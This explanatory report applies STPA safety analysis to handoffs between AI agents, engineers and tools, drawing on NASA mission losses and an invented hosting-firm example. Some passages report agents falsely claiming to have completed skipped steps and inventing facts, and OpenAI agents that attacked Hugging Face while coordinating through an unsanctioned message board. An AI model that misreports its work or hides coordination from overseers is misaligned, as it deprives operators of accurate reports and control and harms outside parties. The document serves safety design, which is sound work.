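# Hazards at handoffs between AI agents and human operators, tools and other agents

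## What is passed at a handoff and how it can cause harm

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop in which the model plans a step, calls a tool, reads the result and plans again. A tool is a program or service that the agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a customer database or a payment system. An operator is a person who supervises the agent, approves its actions or takes over from it. A handoff occurs when one of these parties (the sender) passes a task, an action or a decision to another (the receiver). Handoffs deserve separate study because they can go wrong even when every party works as its designers intended.

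Hospitals had to deal with handoff errors long before anyone linked AI agents together, because patients change wards and nurses change shifts. *Handoffs, safety culture, and practices* (Lee, Phan and colleagues, 2016) cites estimates that implicate handoff errors in nearly 80% of serious events between 2004 and 2014. It also cites a 2006 evaluation that put the share at 35% or more, so the figure depends a good deal on who counts and how.

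In this invented example, a web-hosting firm handles 200 server closures a day. An intake agent reads each customer's request and passes it to a planning agent (handoff H1). The planning agent passes a plan to an executor agent (H2), which calls two tools, `delete_server` and `issue_refund` (H3). Before each deletion, the executor asks the on-call engineer for approval (H4), and when it gets stuck, it hands the job over to the engineer (H5). The firm has one strict rule, that nobody deletes a server until someone has confirmed a backup. A rule like this, which forbids an action until something else has happened, is a binding condition.

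### Information, authority and responsibility

A handoff can transfer information, authority and responsibility. Information is what the receiver learns about the work so far. The handoff record is whatever carries this information, such as a summary, a form or a full log. Authority is the power to carry out or order an action. Responsibility is the duty to see that the outcome is acceptable and to answer for it.

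A handoff can pass some of these without the others. Suppose the executor gets stuck on a server that will not shut down and posts its full log to the engineer's channel. The engineer now has the information, but the job is still assigned to the executor, only the executor's credentials give access to the server, and the engineer reasonably assumes the log is a courtesy copy. Suppose instead that the ticketing system reassigns the job to the engineer with only the line "closure incomplete". Under the firm's rules, the engineer is then responsible for the server, but knows almost nothing about it and lacks the access rights to cancel a deletion the executor has already queued.

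A handoff can also pass on authority without the relevant information or responsibility. When the planning agent orders a deletion, the executor gains the power to destroy that server. But the planning agent may not tell the executor that the backup, recorded in its notes, is still running, or hand over the job of checking on it.

Medicine has made similar distinctions for some time. *What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit* adopts Cohen and colleagues' definition of a handover as an exchange of information that accompanies a transfer of either control over the patient or responsibility for them. Lee and colleagues tried to measure information, personal responsibility and accountability between units separately, using a 2010 staff survey from 885 American hospitals. Handoff ratings for all three predicted how safe staff thought their hospital was, about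 equally, after adjusting for size, type, ownership and staffing. The measure is weak, though, because the only survey item on personal responsibility is about whether shift changes are problematic for patients and does not mention responsibility. Their reasoning is more useful than their regression. They suggest that a doctor who feels she is "just covering" for a colleague may get a complete briefing and still not form a proper picture of what the patient needs.

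### Failed parts and unsafe interactions

In older methods of safety engineering, an analyst divides a system into components, estimates how likely each is to fail and combines the estimates. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook teaches a newer method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), accept that this approach worked well for older electromechanical systems. They object to its assumptions that a component behaves the same on its own as it does among the others and that components interact in direct and known ways.

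In an unsafe interaction, each part meets its specification but the combination causes harm. For example, a car rental company on the coast of Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars on board. Nobody was hurt, but the cars could not be driven ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The devices and the ferries both worked as specified, so testing the device by itself would not have revealed the problem.

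In a paper on classifying the parts of complex systems, Ladkin points out that whether a failure counts as a component failure or an interaction failure depends on how the analyst divides up the system. If the analyst treats the ferry and its cargo as one machine, the anti-theft device becomes a part unfit for its place. The distinction still helps an analyst decide where to look, because a test against the specification can find a broken part, but finding an unsafe interaction requires examining what passes between the parts.

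### The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999, minutes into the engine burn that should have put it into orbit around Mars. The contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, operated the spacecraft, and navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) worked out its position and course. The spacecraft used spinning wheels to steady itself and periodically fired small thrusters to remove the momentum that built up in them. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course, so the navigators needed to know how hard the thrusters had pushed. A program on the ground calculated this and wrote it to a file for them.

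According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification for that file required newton-seconds, the metric unit of impulse (force multiplied by time), but the program wrote pound-seconds. The navigation software read the numbers as metric. Because one pound of force is 4.45 newtons, it counted each push at less than a quarter of its true size. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, because sunlight pressed unevenly on the craft's lopsided solar array. Engineers had planned to cancel this effect by flipping the craft over once a day, but they later dropped the plan and nobody told the navigators.

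This simple error lasted until September partly because some of its effect did not show in the tracking data. The navigators relied on Doppler shift, which reveals motion along the line between the Earth and the spacecraft, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. For the first four months, the files had so many format errors that the navigators worked instead from emails announcing each firing. In April 1999, within a week of getting usable files, it was apparent that the numbers understated the effect of the firings, but the team pursued the discrepancy by email and not through the formal procedure for tracking anomalies. Meanwhile, the spacecraft was correctly calculating the effect itself, in metric units, and sending the results to Earth, but the navigators did not know these data existed until long after launch. They had joined shortly before launch and had taken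 no part in testing the ground software. They had also inherited a navigation plan from the development team and, in the board's judgement, did not treat it as their own.

The craft was meant to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest. In the final week the navigators' estimates fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival they fell to as low as 110 km. The craft could survive as low as 80 km. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path, but it had never prepared or tested one, and it let the programmed sequence run. A later reconstruction put the closest approach at 57 km.

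The spacecraft "operated as commanded", according to the board's second report, NASA (2000). The board named the ground program's failure to follow its specification as the root cause. But it defined "root cause" as the first action in the chain of events that someone could have systematically controlled, which more or less guarantees an answer near the start of the chain. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999), a week after the accident, Edward Weiler, NASA's associate administrator for space science, blamed the checks that should have caught the error rather than the error itself. The two explanations are compatible, since a faulty program produced the wrong numbers and a badly run handoff let them through for five months.

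The Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost that December, is closer to the ferry case. The cause is not certain, but Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* gives the most likely account. Sensors on the landing legs produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. One group of engineers knew this was normal, but the software requirements did not describe it, so the knowledge did not reach the software designers and they made no allowance for it. The software treated the signal as touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres up. A critic could still blame a component, the software, because it also had a general requirement to guard against premature touchdown signals. Leveson studied five spacecraft accidents, all involving software, and concluded that in most cases the components had operated according to their specifications.

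### How a wrong picture becomes a loss

STPA's terms for this apply to agents with little adjustment. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned want to avoid, such as destroyed data or an injury. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a chemical plant that releases toxic material on a day when the weather keeps it away from people, so the hazard causes no loss. At the hosting firm, the hazard is that a server is gone and no confirmed backup exists. The firm can control that hazard, but whether a loss follows depends on whether the customer still needed the data and had kept a copy, which the firm can't control.

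A controller is a person or machine that gives commands to a process and receives feedback, which is information about the state of that process. The executor controls the servers, and the planning agent controls the executor. A diagram of all such relations is called a control structure. Every controller also has a process model, which is its set of assumptions about the thing it controls. For a person this is a mental picture, and for an agent it is largely the text it has to work from.

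A controller chooses commands based on its process model, so a wrong model can lead an otherwise sound controller to issue a harmful command. Poor handoffs usually cause losses in this way. The receiver has only the record of work that the sender dealt with directly, so it takes errors in the record as fact, and even a competent receiver will act on them. The Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators, for example, did correct calculations on numbers that were 4.45 times too small.

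At the hosting firm, the planning agent might start a backup and write "backup taken care of" in the plan. The executor reads this as confirmation and tells the engineer that a backup is in place. The engineer therefore approves the deletion, and `delete_server` deletes the server. The half-finished backup then fails because its source is gone. Feedback might have corrected the executor's mistake, but the only feedback it got was the tool's reply, "deleted", which was true but unrelated to the backup.

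The claim that this route is the usual one is based on how control works, not on a count of accidents. Harm can also occur in other ways. For example, an engineer who has an accurate picture of the situation but no access rights cannot intervene.

### What changes when the sender is a language model

An auditor could have found the Mars error by comparing the file with the document that required newton-seconds. When one language model writes to another, there is often no such document. The record is free text, and "backup taken care of" may mean that someone has scheduled the backup, that it is running, or that someone has checked the finished copy. Hospitals have tried to reduce this kind of ambiguity with fixed formats. In one of them, I-PASS, the clinician handing over the patient gives the severity of the illness, a summary, pending actions and contingency plans, and the receiving clinician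 then restates the case. *When teamwork is not enough* reports that such formats can reduce errors, though generally only with training and continued monitoring. However, free text can record unusual circumstances for which a form has no field.

A language model's false report can read as smoothly as a true one, whereas a corrupt file usually looks corrupt, as JPL's did for four months. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that succeeds at a five-step task after doing only the first and last steps, then reports that it did all five. If one of the skipped steps was the backup check, the next agent has no reason to doubt that it was done. The paper also describes agents that invent facts to fill gaps, and agents that lose earlier instructions, including safety instructions, as the text they are handling grows. Even when the record is correct,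 the receiving model may disregard it in favour of older information from its training.

A language model can also respond differently to the same input on different runs, and a small change in wording can change the response a lot. Suppose the executor misreads one plan in a thousand (another invented figure). At 200 closures a day, it would misread one about every five days, but a tester who tried the handoff fifty times would most likely see no misreadings.

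Two agents also share no memory, even if both run on the same model. Each works from its context window, the text that the surrounding software supplies for that run. Colleagues on the same shift pick up much that nobody writes down, but an agent gets the record and whatever else its designers let it read, such as a shared log.

Bellay and colleagues argue from examples in their position paper and give no error rates, and these rates will in any case have changed with newer models. Missing memory is a different problem because even a better model cannot read a note that nobody sent, though it may be more likely to ask about the backup.

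### The order of work

NASA's board saw no fault tree (a diagram that works back from a loss to its possible causes) or any other advance analysis of what could go wrong on the two Mars missions. For a system of agents, that analysis begins with a map of every handoff, including those that nobody thinks of as handoffs. The analyst then identifies the hazards at each handoff and rates them by severity and frequency, because no firm can fix everything at once. Designing safeguards comes after that and depends on who or what receives the handoff, because the safeguards that protect a call to `delete_server` will do little for an engineer phoned at three in the morning.

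Someone then has to assign responsibility for each handoff to a named person or team. The Mars board repeatedly asked "Who's in charge?", and NASA records that people hesitated when they tried to name the mission manager. Finally, the firm needs to keep enough evidence that, when a server disappears without a backup, it can trace which handoff allowed it and correct the map.

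## Mapping every handoff in the system

The first two of STPA's four steps produce the map. The analyst identifies which losses and hazards matter, then draws who commands whom and what feedback they receive. Starting with losses keeps the map manageable, because a system of agents passes far more messages than anyone could study, and most of them can't cause harm.

### Stating the losses and hazards

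Leveson and Thomas identify losses by listing the people with a stake in the system, asking what each of them values, and restating each value as a loss. A loss should not mention a component or a cause, so the list could include "destroyed data" but not "tool error".

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts this procedure to agents. Its example is a calendar agent that reschedules clashing meetings and emails the invitees. The stakeholders are the user, who values privacy, and the invitees, who value prompt news of changes, so leaking private information and notifying invitees late both count as losses. In the example, the user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting, and the agent names the appointment in its email to colleagues. The leak happens even though nobody attacks the agent and the calendar and email tools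 work as designed.

For the hosting firm, whose details here are all invented, the losses might be:

- L1: a customer loses data they still need
- L2: the firm or a customer loses money
- L3: outsiders see a customer's private data

The hazards come next. Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because it hides the condition that the analyst is supposed to spell out, and they suggest a maximum of about seven to ten. The hosting firm needs only three:

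- a server is gone and no confirmed backup exists (L1)
- a server is still running after the customer's closing date (L2, L3)
- a refund differs from what the firm owes (L2)

Reducing the risk of either of the first two can increase the risk of the other. A firm that never deletes anything avoids the first but encounters the second, so blocking deletions is not always the safe choice.

Each hazard can be restated as a constraint that forbids it. The first hazard becomes the firm's binding condition on backups. Leveson and Thomas also write constraints for what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. If a server has been removed without a confirmed backup, the firm must notice and try to recover the data before something else overwrites the disk.

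### Drawing the control structure

In the diagram, each controller sits above what it controls. Commands run down, feedback runs up, and messages between parties that do not command each other run sideways. The arrows show what one party can send another, regardless of the cable or software that carries it. They do not mean that the receiver will obey a command or that feedback will arrive.

Leveson and Thomas build the diagram in a fixed order. They identify the controllers, give each one its responsibilities and work out which commands it needs to meet them. Then they ask what information each controller needs to choose those commands well, and what feedback would provide it. They label arrows by content, so the arrow to `delete_server` should read "delete this server" rather than "command".

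From bottom to top, the hosting firm's diagram has the two tools, the executor, the planning agent and the on-call engineer. The intake agent is harder to place. Its message sets the planning agent to work, but Leveson and Thomas do not count triggering a response as control. For them, control involves pursuing a goal and usually supervising the party below. The intake agent supervises nobody, so H1 runs sideways. H2 and H3 run down. H4 goes up as a question and comes back down as an approval. H5 fits badly because the job itself moves from the executor to the engineer, and the diagram has no arrow for that.

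Mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the analysis. If the analyst draws a command as feedback, they will still consider, in a later step of STPA, what happens when that feedback is missing or late.

Drawing the diagram can expose flaws before any further analysis. Suppose the planning agent starts each backup by calling a backup service, and the service reports back to the planning agent. No arrow runs from the service to the executor, which orders the deletion. The executor therefore lacks the feedback it needs to choose a safe command, which Leveson and Thomas list among the flaws a diagram can make obvious. They also mention feedback that goes to someone who can't act on it, and two controllers that can send conflicting commands without noticing. The call to the backup service is also a handoff that H1 to H5 leave out, so it needs its own row in the firm's records.

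### Choosing the level of detail

Leveson and Thomas start their diagram with a few large boxes and break them down as the analysis requires. For example, they draw two or three pilots as one "flight crew". An analyst can move on once the diagram has at least one controller, one command and one controlled process, though it makes no sense to leave out what is already known.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that uses coding agents on its own software. They deliberately kept their diagram coarse, because splitting monitoring, code review, access control and the rest into their parts would have made it too dense for an exploratory study. This makes the diagram less useful for finding handoffs, since it doesn't show the ones inside each box.

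A reasonable rule is to split a box when its parts could have different information about the job or different powers over it. The planning agent and the executor need separate boxes because they share no memory and only the executor can delete servers. The software that carries a deletion request across the network can stay inside a larger box as long as it passes the request on unchanged. If it also resends requests that get no answer, it is making decisions and needs its own box. The analyst can stop when no remaining box needs splitting.

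Even with such a rule, the map depends on who draws it. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different diagrams and identify different hazards from the same sources. They regard this as normal for such methods, which make the analyst's judgements visible so that others can check them. Two people at the hosting firm could therefore draw the map separately and compare their versions. If only one of them has drawn a particular handoff, the other probably took it for granted.

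How fully handoffs can be mapped also depends on the agents' scope. Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to agents built for one task, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. The hosting firm's agents have narrow jobs, so the firm may be able to list every handoff. A map of a general assistant's handoffs can cover the tools and people the assistant can reach, but not everything it might pass to them.

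### The handoff register

The register has one row for each handoff and records details that don't fit on the diagram. *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems* (McDermott and Folds, 2024) lists what the parties may have to tell each other when authority changes hands: intent, rules, operational plans, and capabilities and limitations. Much of this is hard to send. The sender can state the intent directly, but only in broad and subjective terms. The rules are usually kept somewhere else, the plans need adjusting in near real time, and capabilities and limitations come from design or training and are generally not accessible. The "what is sent" column should therefore also note anything important that the receiver has to look up elsewhere.

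The register for the hosting firm might begin like this, again with invented details:

| Handoff | Sender and receiver | What is sent | Authority moved | Responsible afterwards | Feedback that returns | If nothing arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Intake agent to planning agent | Summary of the customer's request, server ID, closing date | Permission to plan this closure | Nobody named | None | The server keeps running until the customer complains |
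| H2 | Planning agent to executor | Plan in free text; the backup rule is in a separate policy | Permission to close this server | Nobody named | "Done" or "stuck" | The closure stalls and nobody gets an alert |
| H3 | Executor to `delete_server` and `issue_refund` | Server ID, or customer ID and amount | None; the tools act with the executor's access rights | Nobody named | "Deleted" or "paid", or an error | The executor cannot tell whether the tool acted |
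| H4 | Executor to engineer, and back | Request to delete, with a one-line reason | The engineer's approval lets the executor delete | Engineer, for the approval | Yes or no | Not decided |
| H5 | Executor to engineer | Full log and a message that the executor is stuck | Control of the job, but not the executor's access rights | Engineer, for the rest of the job | None | The job sits half done |

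An agent can't be held responsible for an outcome the way a person or a company can, so the responsibility column needs a person or a team. Three rows have neither, and the firm should leave them marked "nobody named" until someone accepts the duty, because a plausible guess would hide the gap.

Designers often give the last column the least thought because they tend to picture the message arriving. The blank at H4 is the most serious here. If the executor's software treats no reply as approval, it will delete servers whenever the engineer's phone is off.

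The feedback column should also record how long the feedback takes. Carlucci and colleagues built a model from public documents that includes a 30-minute monitoring delay, and they question whether that is short enough given how fast agents act. If the hosting firm's 200 daily closures are spread evenly over 24 hours, about four go through in half an hour.

### Nine dynamics of collaborative control

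H5 fits badly into the diagram because the diagram gives each party a fixed place. Aircraft engineers have run into the same difficulty while trying to build machines that work with people, or with each other, as human teams do. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) names nine dynamics that occur when several controllers work together. The table gives an invented example of each at the hosting firm and notes whether an ordinary control diagram shows it.

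| Dynamic | Instance | Shown in an ordinary diagram? |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral coordination | Two executors tell each other which servers they have taken | Yes, as a sideways arrow |
| Shared authority | The executor and the engineer can both delete the same server | Yes, as two controllers above one process |
| Mutually closing control loops | The executor deletes a server, and the planning agent checks that it has gone and tells the executor | Partly: the arrows appear, but not how much each party relies on the other |
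| Cognitive alignment | The executor and the engineer hold the same belief about the backup | No |
| Transfer of authority | The engineer takes over a stuck closure (H5) | No |
| Dynamic authority | The firm lets the executor issue larger refunds during the month-end rush | No |
| Dynamic hierarchy | During an outage, the executor takes orders from the engineer and not from the planning agent | No |
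| Dynamic membership | The firm starts three more executors on a busy morning and stops them at night | No |
| Dynamic connectivity | The chat service fails, so the executor can reach the tools but not the engineer | No |

The last column follows from the drawing conventions. Leveson and Thomas allow sideways messages and several controllers above one process, and they warn that controllers sharing a process may each assume that another has acted. But a diagram shows the system at one moment, so it can't show that an arrow or a box will later appear, move or vanish. It also misses cognitive alignment, because nothing in it compares one controller's process model with another's. Kopeikin and colleagues say more generally that the accident model behind STPA does not fully define these interactions.

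They propose a richer diagram in which each controller also has a model of its collaborators, and lines between controllers show who can message or merely observe whom. Kopeikin's doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), develops this into a method called STPA-Teaming, which also searches for unsafe combinations of commands. A small firm can get some of the benefit with less work by drawing the ordinary diagram before and after each change. For H5, the second drawing would show the engineer above a server that only the executor has the rights to touch.

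The evidence for the nine dynamics comes from aerospace. Kopeikin and colleagues sorted 101 interactions from the field's literature and found that systems not yet in service tended to show more of the dynamics than systems already flying, though they caution that the sample is not representative. When Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, it found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. That is a single case, and the method's inventor ran the test. Still, several of the dynamics are routine in agent software, where an engineer can start three more executors with far less planning than it takes to add three aircraft to a formation.

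### Handoffs that are easy to miss

Diagrams omit some handoffs because the sender and the receiver have the same name. In compaction, for example, the software replaces an agent's working history with a shorter summary when the history grows too long. The diagram shows one executor, but after compaction that executor has only the information in the summary. If compaction happens after every 40 closures (an invented figure), 200 closures a day involve about five of these handoffs.

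A restarted session is similar but can lose more. If the executor's software crashes halfway through a closure, the new session starts from whatever the old one saved, which may be nothing. The new session may have no record that a refund has already gone out.

An automatic retry is also a handoff, made by a program that people rarely think of as a party. Suppose the executor calls `issue_refund`, no reply comes, and the connecting software sends the call again. If the first call worked and only its reply was lost, the customer gets two refunds, but the executor might see only one successful call.

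The model can also change partway through a task, for instance when the usual one is overloaded and the software switches to another. A different model then interprets the same record. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools that assist with safety analysis and found, among other hazards, that two documents could come from different model versions without anyone being told. The register should therefore treat a switch as a handoff and note who or what can cause it.

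Finally, the person in the "on-call engineer" role changes from shift to shift. For example, the executor might ask for approval at 5.55 pm, five minutes before a shift ends. The engineer who read the request then goes home, and the one who answers it may have seen only its last line. H4 then contains a second handoff, from one engineer to the other, and the only record of it may be a brief remark by the departing engineer.

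### Channels that nobody designed

The handoffs above are part of the system's intended design, but others happen through channels that nobody meant to create. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents coordinated the attack through a shared message board that nobody had sanctioned, even though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. A map based on the intended design would have shown no connection between these agents.

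The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents' wider activity went unnoticed for two months, and that OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation and limited it to the week of the attack. The finding shows that such channels can arise even where a leading developer intends isolation, but not how common they are. Agents in an ordinary business may have little reason to seek one out.

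An undesigned channel can exist even when no agent is trying to evade anyone and no message is addressed to a receiver. Kopeikin and colleagues' classification of controllers separates active messaging from passive observation, in which one controller learns by watching another. Suppose the hosting firm's intake agent copies a customer's email into the notes on a ticket, including the line "I've already backed everything up". The executor opens the ticket to find the server's ID and reads the note. It now has a claim about the backup that bypassed the planning agent, and it may mistake the customer's private copy for the firm's own confirmed backup.

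To find such channels, the analyst has to start from what each agent can reach rather than what its designers expected it to use. Anything that one party can write to and another can read, such as ticket notes, a shared folder or a database field, is a possible handoff. The firm can then give each one a row in the register or remove the access. It will probably keep ticket notes and record them, since staff need them, but it can remove access to a shared folder that no task requires.

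### Checking the map against the logs

The analyst can test the map by following a batch of finished closures, including some that went wrong, through the logs. Every transfer from one party to another should have a row in the map. If one doesn't, the map is missing a handoff. When a row matches nothing in the logs, either the handoff never happens or nobody logs it.

The second possibility matters because the logs have gaps too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* includes unlogged AI calls among its hazards. Comparing records kept by different parties helps find these gaps. Suppose the executors' logs list 200 deletions on a day when `delete_server`'s own log lists 206 (invented numbers). The six extra calls may be automatic retries, or they may come from another program with access to the tool. Either way, the register needs a new row.

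If another AI model reads the thousands of entries, the agents' explanations may mislead it. According to The Indian Express, METR's AI-assisted analysis used models similar to those in the incident, and the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the analysis "very credulous". An ordinary program can do this check by matching tool calls to rows, without reading the agents' explanations.

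An incomplete map also leaves signs in the diagram, such as control actions with no named party to carry them out. In AI companies' published safety frameworks and the laws that apply to those companies, Carlucci and colleagues found four such actions, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict an AI system. The documents described controls such as sandboxing, which restricts what an agent's software can touch, but didn't identify who writes the policies that those controls enforce. They named no one who could cut back an AI system's deployment, although they did name someone who could expand it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may well have people in these roles whom they haven't disclosed.

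The hosting firm can check its own diagram with the same questions. Someone must decide which servers the executor may delete, and someone should be able to revoke that permission at short notice. If the diagram shows neither person, the analyst has to ask around, and may find that a colleague left off the diagram is responsible or that no one is.

The map also goes out of date. A new tool or a change to an agent's permissions can create a handoff that isn't on the map, so the firm should compare the map with the logs again after every such change.

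## Finding the hazards at each boundary

The same message can be harmless at one time and disastrous at another, so a map of who sends what to whom is not enough to identify the hazards. In STPA's third step, the analyst works out when each command on the map would be unsafe, and in the fourth, how that could happen.

### When a command is unsafe

Leveson and Thomas define an unsafe control action as a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under bad enough conditions. The context matters because few commands are harmful in every context. The hosting firm wants the executor to delete some servers, so `delete_server` is unsafe only in certain contexts.

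A controller can get a command wrong in four ways: failing to give it, giving it when it shouldn't, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Leveson and Thomas claim that this list is provably complete. They count a command for too much or too little as one given when it shouldn't be, such as an automatic braking command that is too weak for an aircraft's landing.

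For the executor's calls to `delete_server`, the four types might produce these entries, all invented:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Missed deletion: the closing date has passed and a confirmed backup exists, but the executor does not call the tool | The server is still running after the closing date |
| Given | Unbacked deletion: the executor calls the tool when no confirmed backup exists | The server is gone and no confirmed backup exists |
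| Given | Wrong-server deletion: the executor calls the tool on a server that its customer wants to keep | Not on the firm's list |
| Wrong time or order | Stale-backup deletion: the executor calls the tool three days after the backup, and the customer has changed files since | The server is gone and the newer files have no backup |
| Too short or too long | None, because the call has no duration | None |

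The stale backup is the most useful hazard to find, because everyone followed the firm's rule. Someone confirmed a backup before the executor deleted the server, but the rule sets no limit on the backup's age.

The wrong-server deletion exposes a different gap. If the firm has a backup of that server, the data is safe and none of the firm's three hazards has occurred, yet the customer's website is offline. Leveson and Thomas treat an unsafe control action that leads to none of the listed hazards as a sign that the list is incomplete. The firm should therefore add a fourth hazard, that a server its customer still needs is not running.

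They also advise checking every "none". Here, "none" is correct for a single call, but the backup runs for some time, so the planning agent could stop it too soon and leave an incomplete copy.

Two of their rules for writing these entries are easy to break. First, the context should describe the actual conditions, not what the controller believes. "The executor calls `delete_server` when it wrongly takes the backup as confirmed" describes only one cause of a deletion without a backup, and an analyst who writes it that way may never look for the others. Second, an entry should be kept even if a safeguard exists. The engineer's approval at H4 might stop a deletion without a backup, but the firm would still rather the executor never attempted one.

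Inverting an entry gives a constraint on one controller. The entry for deleting a server without a backup becomes "the executor must not call `delete_server` when no confirmed backup exists". Unlike the firm's general rule, this constraint specifies whose behaviour the firm has to check.

### How it could happen

A loss scenario explains what could cause an unsafe control action, or how a hazard could arise without one. To explain a deletion made without a backup, the analyst works backwards from the call. The executor's instructions might omit the backup rule, or the planning agent might have ordered the deletion outright. The executor might also have a wrong process model, which needs further analysis because it can have several causes.

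Suppose the backup service replies "completed" whenever its job ends, even if the job copied nothing. The reply is true, and the executor reads the word in its ordinary sense. Leveson and Thomas describe the same problem in aircraft, where a wheel-speed sensor can correctly report zero because the wheels have locked while the aircraft is still moving. More careful reading might have helped the executor with "backup taken care of", but it would not help here, so the service has to report something other than the end of the job.

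Feedback can also arrive late or not at all. The backup might fail at 2 pm but the failure report not arrive until 2.20, ten minutes after the executor has deleted the server. Or the executor might ask for the backup status and get no answer, and the surrounding software might fill in the last value it received, "confirmed", from the previous closure. Leveson and Thomas warn about filling in missing feedback with defaults like this.

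They also want each scenario to explain why the failure happens. "The executor does not learn that the backup failed" is unfinished, because nobody can fix the problem without knowing its cause. In one of their real cases, an aircraft's software blocked the pilots from using the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after touchdown, and the plane ran off the end of the runway. The software had not detected the landing, partly because the wheels were skimming over a very wet runway and did not spin as expected.

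A hazard can arise even when the controller gives the right command. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft ahead and gave the command to fire a dummy missile as part of a planned test. An antenna was in the way, so the software instead fired a live missile from a better position. At the hosting firm, `delete_server` might return "deleted" as soon as it puts a request in a queue. If the queue then stalls, the server keeps running past its closing date while the executor's records show it as deleted.

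A tool can also act on a command that nobody is giving any more. An automatic retry might repeat a request to delete a server hours after the first attempt, when the firm has already given that server's ID to a new customer's machine.

To cover deliberate attacks, Leveson and Thomas have the analyst consider whether an adversary could bring about each cause. For example, anyone who can write to the hosting firm's ticket notes could enter "backup confirmed" for the executor to read.

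### From scenarios to requirements

Two of these scenarios lead to requirements that the firm could test (the figures are invented):

- Empty backup: before each deletion, the executor must get the time of the copy and the number of files in it from the backup service. If the service does not answer within 30 seconds, or the copy is incomplete or older than the latest change on the server, the executor must not call `delete_server`.
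- Jammed queue: `delete_server` must reply "accepted" when it queues a request and "deleted" only when the server has gone. If the server is still running 15 minutes after the first reply, the tool must alert the on-call engineer.

A tester can switch off the backup service or block the queue and see what happens. The requirement "The executor must make sure the backup is sound" would not be useful, because no test could clearly show that the executor had violated it.

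The backup requirement can also prevent the executor from ever deleting a server. If a customer's website keeps writing to its log files until the last minute, every backup will be older than the latest change. The firm would need another requirement, perhaps that the server stops accepting changes before the final backup. Otherwise it will have reduced the risk of lost data by leaving servers running too long.

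### What the analysis of single commands misses

In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat applied STPA to a quarry where driverless vehicles carry crushed rock. A central system controls the fleet, but a person can take over one vehicle by remote control, for instance to remove it for repair. The person requests control, and the central system grants it and tells the vehicle to switch modes. This handoff is similar to H5, where the engineer takes over a closure from the executor.

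In their first session, they identified 15 unsafe control actions in a simplified version of the handover. In one, the central system orders the switch by mistake, and the vehicle may move with no controller connected to it.

They conclude that STPA is useful but examines one command at a time, which makes it "impossible" to find dangerous combinations of commands or cascading failures. They say extra analysis is needed for problems such as two machines having different records of the system's state, both parties waiting for each other's message so that nothing happens, and a safe state that exists on paper but that the system cannot reach. They used Petri nets, diagrams that track the states of several parties as messages pass between them, to look for inconsistent states.

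A careful analyst could find some of these problems with ordinary STPA, because Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider what each controller believes about the others. But the table of unsafe control actions has a row for each command and none for combinations, so finding these problems depends on the analyst thinking to look.

### Checking pairs of controllers with STPA-Teaming

STPA-Teaming, Kopeikin's extension of the method, makes this search systematic. The analyst looks for gaps, overlaps, faulty transfers and mismatches of authority, and then for their causes in the way the controllers work together. For the executor and the on-call engineer, the four problems might be:

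- Gap: neither checks the backup.
- Overlap: both issue the customer's refund.
- Faulty transfer: the engineer takes over a stuck closure and decides to keep the server, but a deletion that the executor queued earlier still goes through.
- Mismatch of authority: the engineer answers for the closure, but only the executor's credentials can cancel the deletion.

For the gap, either party, both or neither might do the check, which makes four combinations. The server is safe if at least one party checks properly and acts on the result, so the analyst needs to explain how neither might do so.

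Suppose the executor's instructions say an engineer reviews every deletion. The executor sends "Server 4417, closing date passed, OK to delete?" without checking the backup, because the review is still to come. The engineer knows the firm's rule and assumes the executor would not ask until the backup was confirmed, so she answers yes. The executor takes her answer to mean she has reviewed the deletion and deletes the server, which has no backup.

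Nobody in this exchange said anything false. The question led the engineer to assume that the executor had checked, and her answer led the executor to assume that she had. Neither received feedback that could have corrected the mistake.

An analyst who studied the executor and the engineer separately could easily miss this. The analyst might write in the notes on the executor that an engineer approves each deletion, and in the notes on the engineer that the executor follows the backup rule. Both notes would match the firm's documents. Leveson and Thomas's ban on relying on safeguards would prevent the error if the analyst applied it strictly, but an analyst who has to consider "neither checks" as a separate case is less likely to miss it.

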